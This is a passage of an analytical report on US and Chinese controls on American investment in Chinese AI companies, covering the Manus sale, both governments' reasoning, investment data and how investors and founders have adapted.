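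A third objection is that the sums are small, especially since foreign venture investment in China had already fallen sharply before Part 850 took effect. But if the benefits are intangible, the amount invested is a poor measure of them. Plug and Play, Amidi's startup investment business, introduces young companies to large corporations, and those introductions may be worth more to a robotics startup than the money. This doesn't justify covering every small investor, because an engineer who puts $25,000 into a former classmate's startup brings little prestige and perhaps no useful contacts.

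American investors give up knowledge as well as returns like Benchmark's on Manus. A fund with a board seat learns about a company's costs, customers and research, which outsiders now find harder to discover. *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed-Door Strategy* (Nye and Sun, 2026) describes how Chinese corporate databases began restricting foreign access in 2023, when Chinese authorities also raided the Beijing office of Mintz, an American firm that investigates companies for investors.

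The usual reply is that a fund does not share what it learns, so the US government gains little. But Part 850 requires the fund to report some of it to the government. The October proposal would end that requirement for AI deals.

China's commerce ministry calls the proposed US restrictions discriminatory and an abuse of national security, according to China Daily's *Proposed US investment curbs slammed* (2026).

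### The Chinese argument

The NDRC gave no reasons for its Manus order and denies the substance of the April guidance, so China's argument for the controls has to come from state media, lawyers and researchers at government institutes. Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* collects their comments.

Shen Ziying, a lawyer who works on security reviews, told an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV that there were three risks: foreigners might gain control of important algorithms, a team that did its research in China might take its skills abroad, and the company's training or user data might include sensitive information from China. CGTN (2026), the broadcaster's international channel, adds that AI agents often have permission to work inside their customers' systems, so an agent's new owner might also gain access to other companies' information.

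Chinese commentators also claim that China has a stake in technology developed there. Zhu Youping, a researcher at the NDRC's State Information Center, told Asia Times that Manus had built up its value with domestic resources and then cashed in through an offshore structure. *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the underlying concern as the loss of research that public funding and universities had supported. The argument predates April. In January, UTS (2026), an Australian university, described Beijing as viewing the sale as a "malicious loss of strategic technology".

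The claim is hard to limit because almost every Chinese engineer has benefited from public education. Manus also relied on American money and on models from Anthropic. Zhu and Shen justify the order on the narrower ground that Meta and Manus never filed for the security review. Zhu called it "a ban on evading regulation", not a ban on expanding abroad. On this view, letting the sale stand would have shown other founders how to avoid a review.

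These arguments apply better to acquisitions than to funding rounds, because an investor with 2% of the shares and no special rights can't take the source code. Bloomberg's sources said the April guidance was meant to keep Americans from acquiring stakes in sensitive sectors, but they didn't explain what harm a small stake would do.

Morgan Lewis describes one way American money could draw a company out of China. Pension funds and endowments, worried about their exposure to China, put pressure on the managers of their venture funds. To reduce the risk under American rules, those managers ask startups to move key staff abroad, close their mainland business and stop serving Chinese customers. Some contracts also require the company to buy back the investor's shares if regulators act against it.

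Manus followed much of this path after Benchmark invested. According to Asia Times, it cut a mainland team of more than 120 people to about 40, moved them to Singapore, and blocked Chinese users from its website. There is no public evidence that Benchmark demanded any of this. But officials who expect other companies to follow a similar path have a reason to block the first investment rather than wait for a sale. A narrower rule could let companies accept American money but forbid contracts that require them to leave China.

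The NDRC says that its controls are compatible with openness. In May, its spokesperson Li Chao called opening up a "basic state policy" and said that China supports companies joining the global innovation network, according to Xinhua's *NDRC* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. companies welcome to expand in China* (2026) reports that in September the agency welcomed further expansion by American companies at a roundtable with more than 60 of them. China can welcome this expansion while controlling investment in its AI companies, since an American company can expand a factory in Suzhou without buying shares in a Chinese AI developer.

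CGTN (2026) also argues that clear security boundaries reassure foreign investors. The argument is less persuasive because the NDRC has not explained the Manus order or published its policy on American capital.

### What the controls could cost China

A startup less famous than Moonshot might struggle to replace American money, although the guidance reportedly went to leading companies.

Losing potential buyers may matter more to startups than losing investors. Graham Webster, who studies technology and geopolitics at Stanford, told The New York Times that entrepreneurs will suffer if they can't sell their companies to willing buyers. "The Chinese market is huge, but it's one-fifth of humanity," he said. Going public has also become harder, which *Moonshot AI and Other Chinese Firms Weigh Corporate Overhaul* (Yang and Osawa) links to signals from the securities regulator about companies incorporated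 overseas.

Investors pay less for a company they expect to have trouble selling. Suppose a startup has a 10% chance of selling to an American company for $2 billion, a 10% chance of listing at $1 billion, and an 80% chance of failing. Its expected value is $300 million. If the sale becomes impossible and no other buyer appears, that falls to $100 million.

Homan Yuen of the Californian venture firm Keymaker told The New York Times that founders who can't sell their companies will continue to build them, which could strengthen China's technology industry over time. For that to happen, investors have to be willing to finance the companies for longer.

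Founders could also avoid the problem by starting abroad, as Gordon suggests, and China would then lose the company before it had any technology to protect. One founder in China told The New York Times that most founders are staying and raising money locally, because it is too hard to convince Silicon Valley that a business has separated from China. Beijing is also reportedly restricting overseas travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Semafor's *China tightens controls on outbound investment*. These limits may keep engineers in the country but give students already abroad a reason not to return.

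Foreign Policy objected that undoing the Manus sale would do little to keep the company's knowledge in China. This objection carries less weight if the aim was to deter future sales. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore read the order as a signal of closer scrutiny in strategic fields, according to NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026).

### Retaliation, Manus or a longer policy

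Observers have explained China's 2026 controls as retaliation for American rules, as a response to the Manus sale, and as part of a longer effort to keep technology in China. China may have had different motives for the April guidance, the Manus order and the later regulations.

The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* favours retaliation as the explanation for the reported guidance. It calls the guidance the "inbound mirror" of the American rules and stresses that Bloomberg's story appeared two days after the White House announced a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American ones. But Bloomberg wrote that officials had been instructing companies for weeks, which would put the start of the guidance before that announcement, and Part 850 had already been in force for fifteen months.

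The reported wording is better evidence for retaliation, because the guidance applies only to American capital, whereas restrictions based on a general fear of losing technology would also cover Japanese and German investors. But Bloomberg describes concern about losing technology to a geopolitical rival, which would explain singling out Americans without any wish to retaliate. Retaliation also works best when done publicly, since a government that wants Washington to change its rules has little reason to deny that it has responded to them.

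Retaliation explains some of China's published rules better. In April, the State Council issued a regulation on countering "improper" foreign jurisdiction, and the outbound investment regulation allows countermeasures. The FDD (2026), the think tank where Singleton works, sees China's new investment rules partly as tools against American pressure.

Bloomberg's sources attributed the guidance to the Manus sale, and the timing supports them. Companies received the guidance within four months of Meta's announcement, while officials were still investigating the purchase. The state broadcaster CGTN also condemned companies for "shedding their Chinese identity just before heading offshore". The sale explains the restriction on ByteDance less well, because ByteDance was not leaving China or selling itself to an American company. It also does not fully explain why the ministries proposed broad AI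 export controls in October, after Manus had returned to its former investors.

Nye and Sun argue that China has been reclassifying the movement of people, capital, technology and information out of the country as a security matter, and that Manus is just one recent case. Some of the controls are older than the Manus sale. China extended its technology export rules to certain algorithms in 2020, according to eWeek's *Meta’s Manus Deal Tests China’s Rules on ‘Going to Sea’*. That change followed American pressure on ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business, which suggests that the US government helped bring about this long-running policy.

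The July 2026 outbound regulation fits this reading well. Han Shen Lin of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Financial Express that the regulation's main purpose is to stop companies from selling strategic assets to foreigners (*China expands curbs on foreign deals, tech transfer after Meta-Manus block*). RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, says the regulation gives Beijing control over technology of Chinese origin.

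The April guidance fits Nye and Sun's account less well, because they describe a government trying to keep capital in the country, while the guidance turns foreign capital away. Bloomberg also reports that Beijing had spent years encouraging ambitious companies to work with American financiers. A theory that treats every new control as part of one doctrine is also hard to disprove.

The Manus sale most likely led officials to extend an older policy to funding rounds. The sale explains the timing, while the older policy explains the tools and the rules that followed. American controls probably contributed indirectly by giving startups like Manus a reason to leave China. Direct retaliation fits the timing least well.

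Later decisions could change this assessment. If Chinese officials quietly dropped the guidance now that Manus is back with its former investors, the guidance would look like a response to that one case. If they offered to lift it in exchange for looser American rules, that would suggest retaliation or bargaining. If they extended it to Japanese and Gulf investors, the longer-running policy would be the better explanation.

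### How both governments could expect to gain

It seems odd for both governments to block the same investment. If the deal helps one country at the other's expense, the government of the country that gains should want it.

One explanation is that the two governments are considering different effects of the same investment. American officials may expect the investor to help Moonshot build better models, while Chinese officials expect the same investor to learn Moonshot's plans and encourage it to move abroad, and both can be right. The fund's profits and the founders' wealth may matter little to either government.

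The governments could even agree on all the facts. Suppose each one judges a deal by its own country's gain, minus its rival's gain multiplied by some weight *w*:

score = own gain − *w* × rival's gain

If a deal is worth 3 to each country and *w*, the weight each government puts on the other country's gain, is 1, both governments score the deal at zero. If *w* is 1.5, each scores it at 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, and both want to block it even though both countries would gain. When *w* is 1, the two scores always add up to zero, so both governments could expect to lose only if they disagreed about the facts.

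Acquisitions are less puzzling than funding rounds. Part 850 exempts a complete buyout that moves a company out of Chinese ownership and out of China, the kind of deal Beijing most wants to stop. Both governments seem to think such deals benefit the United States. Geopolitechs suggests that Washington said little about the Manus order because it was already uneasy about the deal, but the documented American inquiry concerned Benchmark's investment, not Meta's purchase. US officials may also have wanted to avoid an argument just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

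The American ban is worthwhile only if US investors offer Chinese companies something that Chinese or Gulf investors can't easily replace. China's refusal makes sense only if US investors would do more harm than good. If they are as valuable as the US government believes, China is denying its own developers real help and must expect that accepting the investment would lead to an even greater loss of technology or control. If they are easy to replace, China loses little by refusing them, but the American ban also achieves little.

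The controls can also reinforce each other. Morgan Lewis argues that when China claims authority over a startup that has moved to Singapore, American officials gain a reason to treat the startup as still Chinese. This argument is fairly weak under Part 850, because the power to block a company's sale is not the same as owning or controlling the company. It might be stronger under the October proposal, which would also cover companies under Chinese "control or direction". China could then forbid a founder who had left the country from selling the startup to an American company, while the United States forbade American funds from investing in it.

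## How investors and founders have adapted, and what the figures show

### American money before the controls

Estimates of American investment in Chinese AI are usually based on a 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of startup deals, for investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021 that included at least one American investor. It found 401 such deals, involving 167 American investors, according to South China Morning Post's *US investors poured billions into Chinese AI firms*. They made up about 17% of all investment deals in Chinese AI companies in that period and 37% of the money raised. GGV Capital, a Californian venture firm, took part in 43 of the 401 deals, compared with 13 for Qualcomm's investment arm and 11 for Intel's.

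The 401 deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, and 91% of the deals took place at venture capital stages, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. The $40.2 billion includes money from all investors in those rounds, and CSET couldn't tell how much of it was American. For example, if a Beijing startup raises $480 million from Chinese investors and $20 million from a California fund, CSET's method adds the full $500 million to the total. If Americans supplied a fifth of the total, their share was about $8 billion.

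The count also misses some American money invested through Chinese venture firms, because a deal database normally lists only the venture firm. American endowments and other institutions have backed Chinese AI startups as limited partners in firms such as Qiming and Matrix Partners China, according to a report by The Information that the Daily Caller News Foundation summarised.

*A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives figures of 243 American investors, 760 deals and 474 companies for 2015 to 2023. Its total of $40.29 billion is only about $90 million above CSET's, although it covers two more years and 359 more deals. Those should have added far more, so the two counts probably use different methods.

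### More recent figures

Rhodium Group's *Big Strides in a Small Yard* (2023) estimates that American venture investment in Chinese startups of all kinds fell 91%, from a peak of $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.27 billion in 2022. By the end of that period, American investors were mostly avoiding chips and other sensitive technology in favour of biotechnology and consumer companies.

The newest data series, from the data company PitchBook, cover AI separately but don't show how many of the foreign investors are American. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) gives annual totals for AI. *2026 APAC Private Capital Outlook* (Tan, Tng and George, 2026) covers Chinese venture capital as a whole, to a slightly later date. *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports a much larger total for AI than PitchBook does.

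| Source | What it measures | Figures | Runs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | American venture investment in China, all sectors | $14.4 billion in 2018, $1.27 billion in 2022 | 2022 |
| Tng and George | Venture investment in Chinese AI companies from all investors | $23.3 billion in 2021, $7.8 billion in 2023, $11.0 billion in 2024, $10.5 billion in 2025, $9.1 billion so far in 2026 | 12 April 2026 |
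| Tng and George | Share of AI deal value in rounds with a foreign investor | 3.7% in 2023, 7.1% in 2025, 21.6% so far in 2026 | 12 April 2026 |
| Tan and colleagues | The same share for all Chinese venture deals | 25.8% in 2025, 47.7% so far in 2026 | 12 June 2026 |
| Yicai Global | Funding of China's AI sector | More than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in the first half of 2026 | June 2026 |

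Yicai's half-year total is more than four times what PitchBook recorded for the whole of 2025. Yicai's total probably includes deals other than venture rounds, or companies that PitchBook doesn't class as AI companies, so the two figures shouldn't be combined into one trend.

Foreign participation seems to have risen since 2023, but one or two large deals can change its share of funding. By PitchBook's stated definition, rounds with a foreign investor totaled about $2 billion in early 2026. The smart-glasses company Rokid raised about that much in a single round in January.

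Tan and colleagues say that foreign investors are concentrating on AI, but their figures show a lower foreign share in AI than in Chinese venture capital overall. One possible explanation is that PitchBook divided the value of AI deals involving foreigners by the value of all Chinese venture deals, not just AI deals. AI made up 19.6% of venture deal value in 2025, so 7.1% of the whole market would be equivalent to 36% of AI deal value. This explanation is only a guess, and it contradicts PitchBook's chart. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the trend in these figures is more reliable than their level.

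American investors are still active. Treasury has received roughly 100 notifications in 21 months, or about 57 a year. That matches the annual average in CSET's data, but the two rates aren't really comparable, because Treasury's figure includes chip deals, leaves out prohibited deals and can count one funding round several times if several Americans join it.

### Why American investment fell

Much of the drop came before China's technology crackdown or the American investment rules began. American venture investment in Chinese startups fell from a 2018 peak that Rhodium then put at $17.4 billion to less than $4 billion in 2019, according to an earlier Rhodium study that Park reported for the Korean newspaper *Asia Economy* in January 2020. Rhodium attributed the fall to a cooler mood in China's technology sector and the political uncertainty of the trade war.

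The crackdown reached its height in 2021, when regulators went after Alibaba, Didi and other internet companies. Venture investment in China still reached a record $130.6 billion that year, the South China Morning Post reported, citing the research firm Preqin. Investment in AI also peaked in 2021, then fell by nearly half in 2022. The crackdown probably contributed to the fall, especially for American funds that had counted on selling their shares after a New York listing. But 2022 also brought long Covid lockdowns in China and sharply higher American interest rates, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the fall the crackdown caused.

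President Biden's order of August 2023 came after the 91% fall, but American policy may still have contributed to it, because investors can react to a rule they expect. Rhodium Group notes that the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had talked about examining outbound investment two years earlier. Fortune (2023) reported that many venture capitalists had already pulled back from China because they saw deals there as risky, and that a House committee had written to four firms to express "serious concern" about their Chinese investments.

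The figures also show no obvious break in January 2025, when Part 850 took effect. Total venture investment in Chinese AI fell from $11.0 billion in 2024 to $10.5 billion in 2025, while the number of deals rose from 917 to 1,013. American investment could have fallen sharply without showing up in these totals, since Gulf or Japanese investors also count as foreign.

China's April 2026 guidance is too recent for the figures to show any effect. PitchBook's AI series ends on 12 April, twelve days before Bloomberg reported the guidance, although officials had reportedly started instructing companies some weeks earlier. The series for all sectors continues to 12 June, but it gives only a single total for the period since January. Many rounds that closed in May would also have been under negotiation before the companies heard from the NDRC.

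The available data cannot separate the effects of American rules, Chinese regulation, the trade war and the general slump in venture capital. They show that most of the decline came before either Part 850 or the April guidance existed. But investors may have pulled back early because they expected American rules, so the timing doesn't rule out American policy as a cause.

### Studies with a comparison group

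A better way to isolate a rule's effect is to compare the industries it covers with similar industries it doesn't cover. If investment falls by 30% in the first group and 10% in the second, the rule may explain only the 20-percentage-point difference. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, examines the 2021 crackdown by comparing 41 Chinese industries in which Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and other big platforms had been active with 127 in which they had not. After the government issued antitrust guidelines for platforms in February 2021, the number of monthly investments in the industries where the platforms had been active fell by 22.66% relative to the others, and the number of new companies fell by 17.37%. Most of the decline in investment was in early-stage funding.

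The result is good evidence that uncertainty about Chinese regulation can put investors off, but it may overstate the effect. Money was moving from internet companies into chips, energy and other "hard" technology at the time. If some investors switched from the affected industries to the others, the gap between the two groups would widen by more than the affected industries lost.

*The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* (Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, 2024) used the same method to study China's earlier Cybersecurity Law, enacted in 2016 and enforced from 2017, and also found a large drop in venture investment.

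The closest parallel to the April guidance is a 2018 US law that let CFIUS examine some minority stakes in technology startups, the kind of investment that China's written security review mostly leaves out. Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025) reviewed research on that change and concluded that the security concern is real, because foreign investment in startups carries knowledge abroad. They also concluded that restricting this investment left American startups with less capital and disrupted the networks of American venture firms.

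None of these studies covers Part 850 or the April guidance, and no comparable study of either seems to exist yet. Researchers could study Part 850 by comparing American participation in Chinese AI rounds with participation in sectors the rules don't cover. Suppose American funds joined 10% of rounds in both AI and biotechnology before 2025, then 4% in AI and 8% in biotechnology afterwards. The rules would account for about four of the six percentage points that AI lost. But biotechnology is a poor comparison because the White House told Treasury in February 2025 to consider restricting investment in it, and American investors may have started avoiding it too. The April guidance would be even harder to study because nobody outside the Chinese government has a full list of the companies that received it.

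### How the adaptations fare under the controls

Investors and founders have responded in several ways, some of them before the controls existed.

| Adaptation | Example | American controls | Chinese controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American firm gives up its Chinese arm | Sequoia, 2023 | Mostly avoided | Not avoided |
| Chinese investors provide the money | DeepSeek, 2026 | Avoided | Avoided |
| Gulf investors provide the money | Zhipu, 2024 | Avoided, if no American takes part | Guidance avoided, security review not |
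| The company lists in Hong Kong | Zhipu and MiniMax, January 2026 | Avoided | Mostly avoided by investors, but the company needs the regulator's cooperation |
| The company moves its parent to China | StepFun, 2026 | Not avoided | Not avoided |
| Founders start the company abroad | Genspark, 2024 | Depends on who owns and runs it | Mostly avoided, if the work never took place in China |

### American firms that gave up their Chinese arms

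Sequoia Capital announced in June 2023 that it would split into three independent firms, one for the United States and Europe, one for China, and one for India and Southeast Asia. The Chinese firm became HSG. Börsen-Zeitung's *US startup investors sever ties with China* says the split turned out to be well timed, because President Biden signed his order soon afterwards.

GGV, the most active American investor in CSET's data, followed in September 2023. It was one of the four firms the House committee had written to. Its American half became Notable Capital, and its Asian half became Granite Asia, which is based in Singapore.

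Separating HSG from Sequoia changes who has to follow the American rules. Once HSG is independent, no American firm controls or advises its funds, so it can back a Beijing developer that Sequoia could not. Any American citizens among HSG's partners would still have to stay out of prohibited deals, and its American limited partners would need an exemption or a contractual assurance before making new commitments.

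The split matters less under Chinese law, where HSG's dollar funds can still count as foreign investors in a security review. If officials applying the April guidance look at limited partners, they could treat money that HSG raised from American endowments as American capital.

The splits also distort the statistics. An analyst might have counted a deal by Sequoia's Chinese arm as American in 2022 and an identical deal by HSG as Chinese in 2024, even if the same limited partners supplied the money. Part of any measured decline in US investment after 2023 could come from this relabelling.

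Old holdings take longer to separate. In May 2026, HSG closed a $3 billion continuation vehicle built around part of its stake in ByteDance, according to Tan and colleagues. A continuation vehicle is a new fund that buys an asset from the manager's older fund, whose limited partners can take cash or move their share into the new one. According to the press report Tan and colleagues cite, American investors were exiting. Exiting would be simpler under Part 850, because selling is never a covered transaction, while joining the new vehicle might count as a new commitment to a foreign fund.

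The Information's *Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures Visit China as Country’s AI Prowess Rises* reports that many American venture capitalists have slashed their Chinese investments but still take trips of several weeks to meet founders there. Neither government's investment controls cover these visits. As long as no money changes hands, a visiting investor can give a founder advice, contacts and some prestige, which the American rules are meant to withhold.

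### Chinese private and state money

Leading Chinese AI developers can now raise billions of dollars at home. *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that the model developer DeepSeek had raised a record $7.4 billion. In October it was raising at least $12 billion in a round backed by Tencent, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). Some reports said the round might double to as much as $15 billion, so the $12 billion may include the $7.4 billion reported in June. Either way, DeepSeek was seeking more than all the venture investment in Chinese AI that PitchBook recorded for 2025.

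A Chinese investor with no American owners or limited partners is outside both sets of controls. Part 850 doesn't apply because no American is involved, and China's security review covers only foreign investors. Money of this kind now dominates Chinese venture capital. Tan and colleagues found that about 90% of the money raised by funds in China in the first half of 2026 was in yuan, and that investors based in Greater China made 85% of commitments to funds there.

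The state supplies part of the funding. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to Tng and George. Many are government guidance funds, which Luong (2024) describes in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. A government agency sets a target size for the fund, contributes 20% to 30% of it, and seeks other investors for the rest. The aim is to share the risk and draw private money into sectors the government favours, but the other investors are often state-owned companies and banks.

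Some evidence suggests that state funds support Chinese companies when American policy hurts them. *Coming to the Rescue*, a study of the trade war, found that private venture funds cut their investment in the industries exposed to American tariffs, while government funds kept investing. But a tariff makes a company less profitable, whereas an investment ban only removes some of its possible investors. Private Chinese funds therefore have less reason to pull out under a ban, so the state may have less lost investment to replace.

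Luong, who co-wrote CSET's investment study, told the commission that state guidance funds often suffer from waste, corruption and poor coordination, and that many regions had set up AI funds despite having few AI companies. Indebted local governments were also struggling, and the amount guidance funds raised fell by 35% in 2022.

Jiang, Pan and Deng reported after Biden's order that some in the industry doubted yuan funds could replace dollar funds, which usually wait longer for a return and accept more risk. Luong gives an example of American investment attracting Chinese money. After Intel's investment arm backed the chip company Eeasy Tech, a state-backed fund in Zhuhai took this as a sign that the company was good and invested more in it. If American investors often attract Chinese money in this way, a startup that loses an American investor may also lose some of the Chinese money that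 would have followed.

Young companies are the most exposed. Tng and George report that early-stage investment in Chinese AI fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, while investors concentrated on fewer, larger and later rounds. China Money Network's *China’s AI Sector Faces Funding Challenges Amid Growing Competition* (2026), which summarises an opinion article in *Fortune*, says that state funds also favour later-stage companies. DeepSeek's success at raising money is therefore weak evidence that small startups can do the same.

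Even the leading Chinese AI companies have much less money than their American rivals. By the same account, American AI companies received more than $380 billion in venture funding between 2023 and 2026. PitchBook's totals for Chinese AI companies from 2023 to mid-April 2026 add up to about $38 billion, roughly a tenth as much, although the two figures may not use the same definitions. American investors could not have closed that gap even without restrictions, because at their peak in 2018 they put about $14 billion a year into all Chinese startups.

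### Gulf and other foreign money

When Biden signed his order, The China Project's *Chinese tech will lose more than money* (2023) reported that observers expected investors from other countries to step in, although Chinese startups might miss American know-how. In May 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that one such investor, Saudi state oil company Aramco's venture fund Prosperity7, had joined a funding round of about $400 million in Zhipu, a Beijing model developer.

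Part 850 wasn't yet in force, and even if it had been, it would have applied to Prosperity7 only if Americans controlled the fund. Any fund manager who was an American citizen might have had to stay out of the deal. In China, a small Saudi stake without special rights would normally need no security review filing, and the April guidance reportedly concerns only American capital.

The rising foreign shares in PitchBook's data suggest that such investors are still active, but nobody has published a breakdown of how much comes from the Gulf. It is also unclear how much of this money replaces American investment. A Gulf fund that joins a round with plenty of Chinese investors may only be taking the place of another Chinese investor.

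### Listings in Hong Kong

Four Chinese AI companies raised a total of $2.4 billion by listing in Hong Kong between 2 and 9 January 2026. They were the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax and the chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX. Tng and George attribute the rush to faster approvals and recovering share prices in Hong Kong, and to political pressure that steered Chinese companies away from New York. New York had become a poor alternative; the self-driving company WeRide, for example, raised only $120 million on Nasdaq in October 2024, at a valuation of $4.3 billion.

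MiniMax was about four years old when it listed, while Chinese AI companies whose investors cashed out in 2025 had typically taken nearly ten years to reach that point. China Money Network interprets the early listings as a sign that these companies urgently needed capital. A listing also lets early investors sell their shares without having to find a foreign buyer for the company, which has mattered more since the Manus order.

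A listing can let American investors buy into a company that US rules had barred them from investing in. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so Part 850 prohibits an American fund from making a covered investment in it. But the fund can buy Zhipu's shares on the Hong Kong exchange, because the exception for listed securities also applies to companies on the Entity List.

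Ordinary purchases on the exchange also usually avoid the Chinese controls, but a company cannot list until the Chinese securities regulator accepts its filing. The government loses little control over who owns the shares later, because it has already decided which companies may sell them.

### Moving the parent company back to China

That decision increasingly depends on where the parent company is registered. MiniMax listed through a Cayman Islands parent and Zhipu listed as a mainland company, but within months the regulator was reportedly pressing other developers to follow Zhipu's example. StepFun was dismantling its offshore structure in April 2026, and Moonshot was doing the same by June. These limits are known mainly from press reports, and no published rule bans offshore-held companies from listing.

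The change causes trouble for anyone holding shares in the Cayman parent. The mainland business has to become the company that investors own, which usually means one of two things for a foreign fund:

- the group buys the fund out, which takes cash and ends the investment;
- the fund exchanges its Cayman shares for shares in the mainland company.

Exchanging Cayman shares for shares in the mainland company may not be possible if China limits foreign ownership in the company's industry, since the offshore structure was set up to avoid those limits. The exchange could also be a problem under American law, because a fund that receives shares in a mainland AI developer acquires an equity interest, and Part 850 might treat that as a new covered transaction even though the fund has put in no new money. An American fund that invested in a startup in 2021 might then be allowed to keep its Cayman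 shares but not exchange them. It would probably ask Treasury for guidance or take the cash.

Moving the parent company to China does not avoid either government's controls. The American rules already treated a developer run from Shanghai as Chinese, and the move makes any Chinese limit on American investment easier to enforce. The benefit to the company is access to the stock market.

### Founders who start abroad

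Manus moved to Singapore after it had built its product, and China undid its sale. Other founders have moved abroad at an earlier stage. Luong told the commission in 2024 that Chinese entrepreneurs and wealthy people who might fund startups were leaving China, especially for Singapore. No good count exists of how many AI founders have left, and the founder who told The New York Times that most were staying was giving an impression.

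Genspark, for example, started outside China. Former executives of the Chinese search company Baidu founded it in California to build an AI search engine, and it raised $60 million in a seed round in June 2024, Reuters reported. Lanchi Ventures, which has Chinese roots and an office in Singapore, led the round.

A company started in California can still count as Chinese under Part 850 if Chinese citizens without American permanent residence own at least half of it. A founder can avoid this by becoming a permanent resident or selling enough shares to other investors. The October 2026 proposal would make this harder, since it would probably also cover companies that a Chinese citizen directs. A company whose chief executive is a Chinese founder with 20% of the shares might then be off limits to the American funds it moved to California to find.

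The Chinese controls are harder to apply to a company that wrote its software in California, has no subsidiary in China and whose founders took no controlled technology with them. The security review office would struggle to describe the sale of such a company as foreign investment within China. The founders could still come under the July 2026 outbound regulation if they were living in China when they set the company up. Keeping engineers in Beijing to save money would weaken the company's position with both governments. Treasury could treat Beijing as the company's principal place of business, and Chinese officials could argue, as they apparently did with Manus, that the technology was Chinese.
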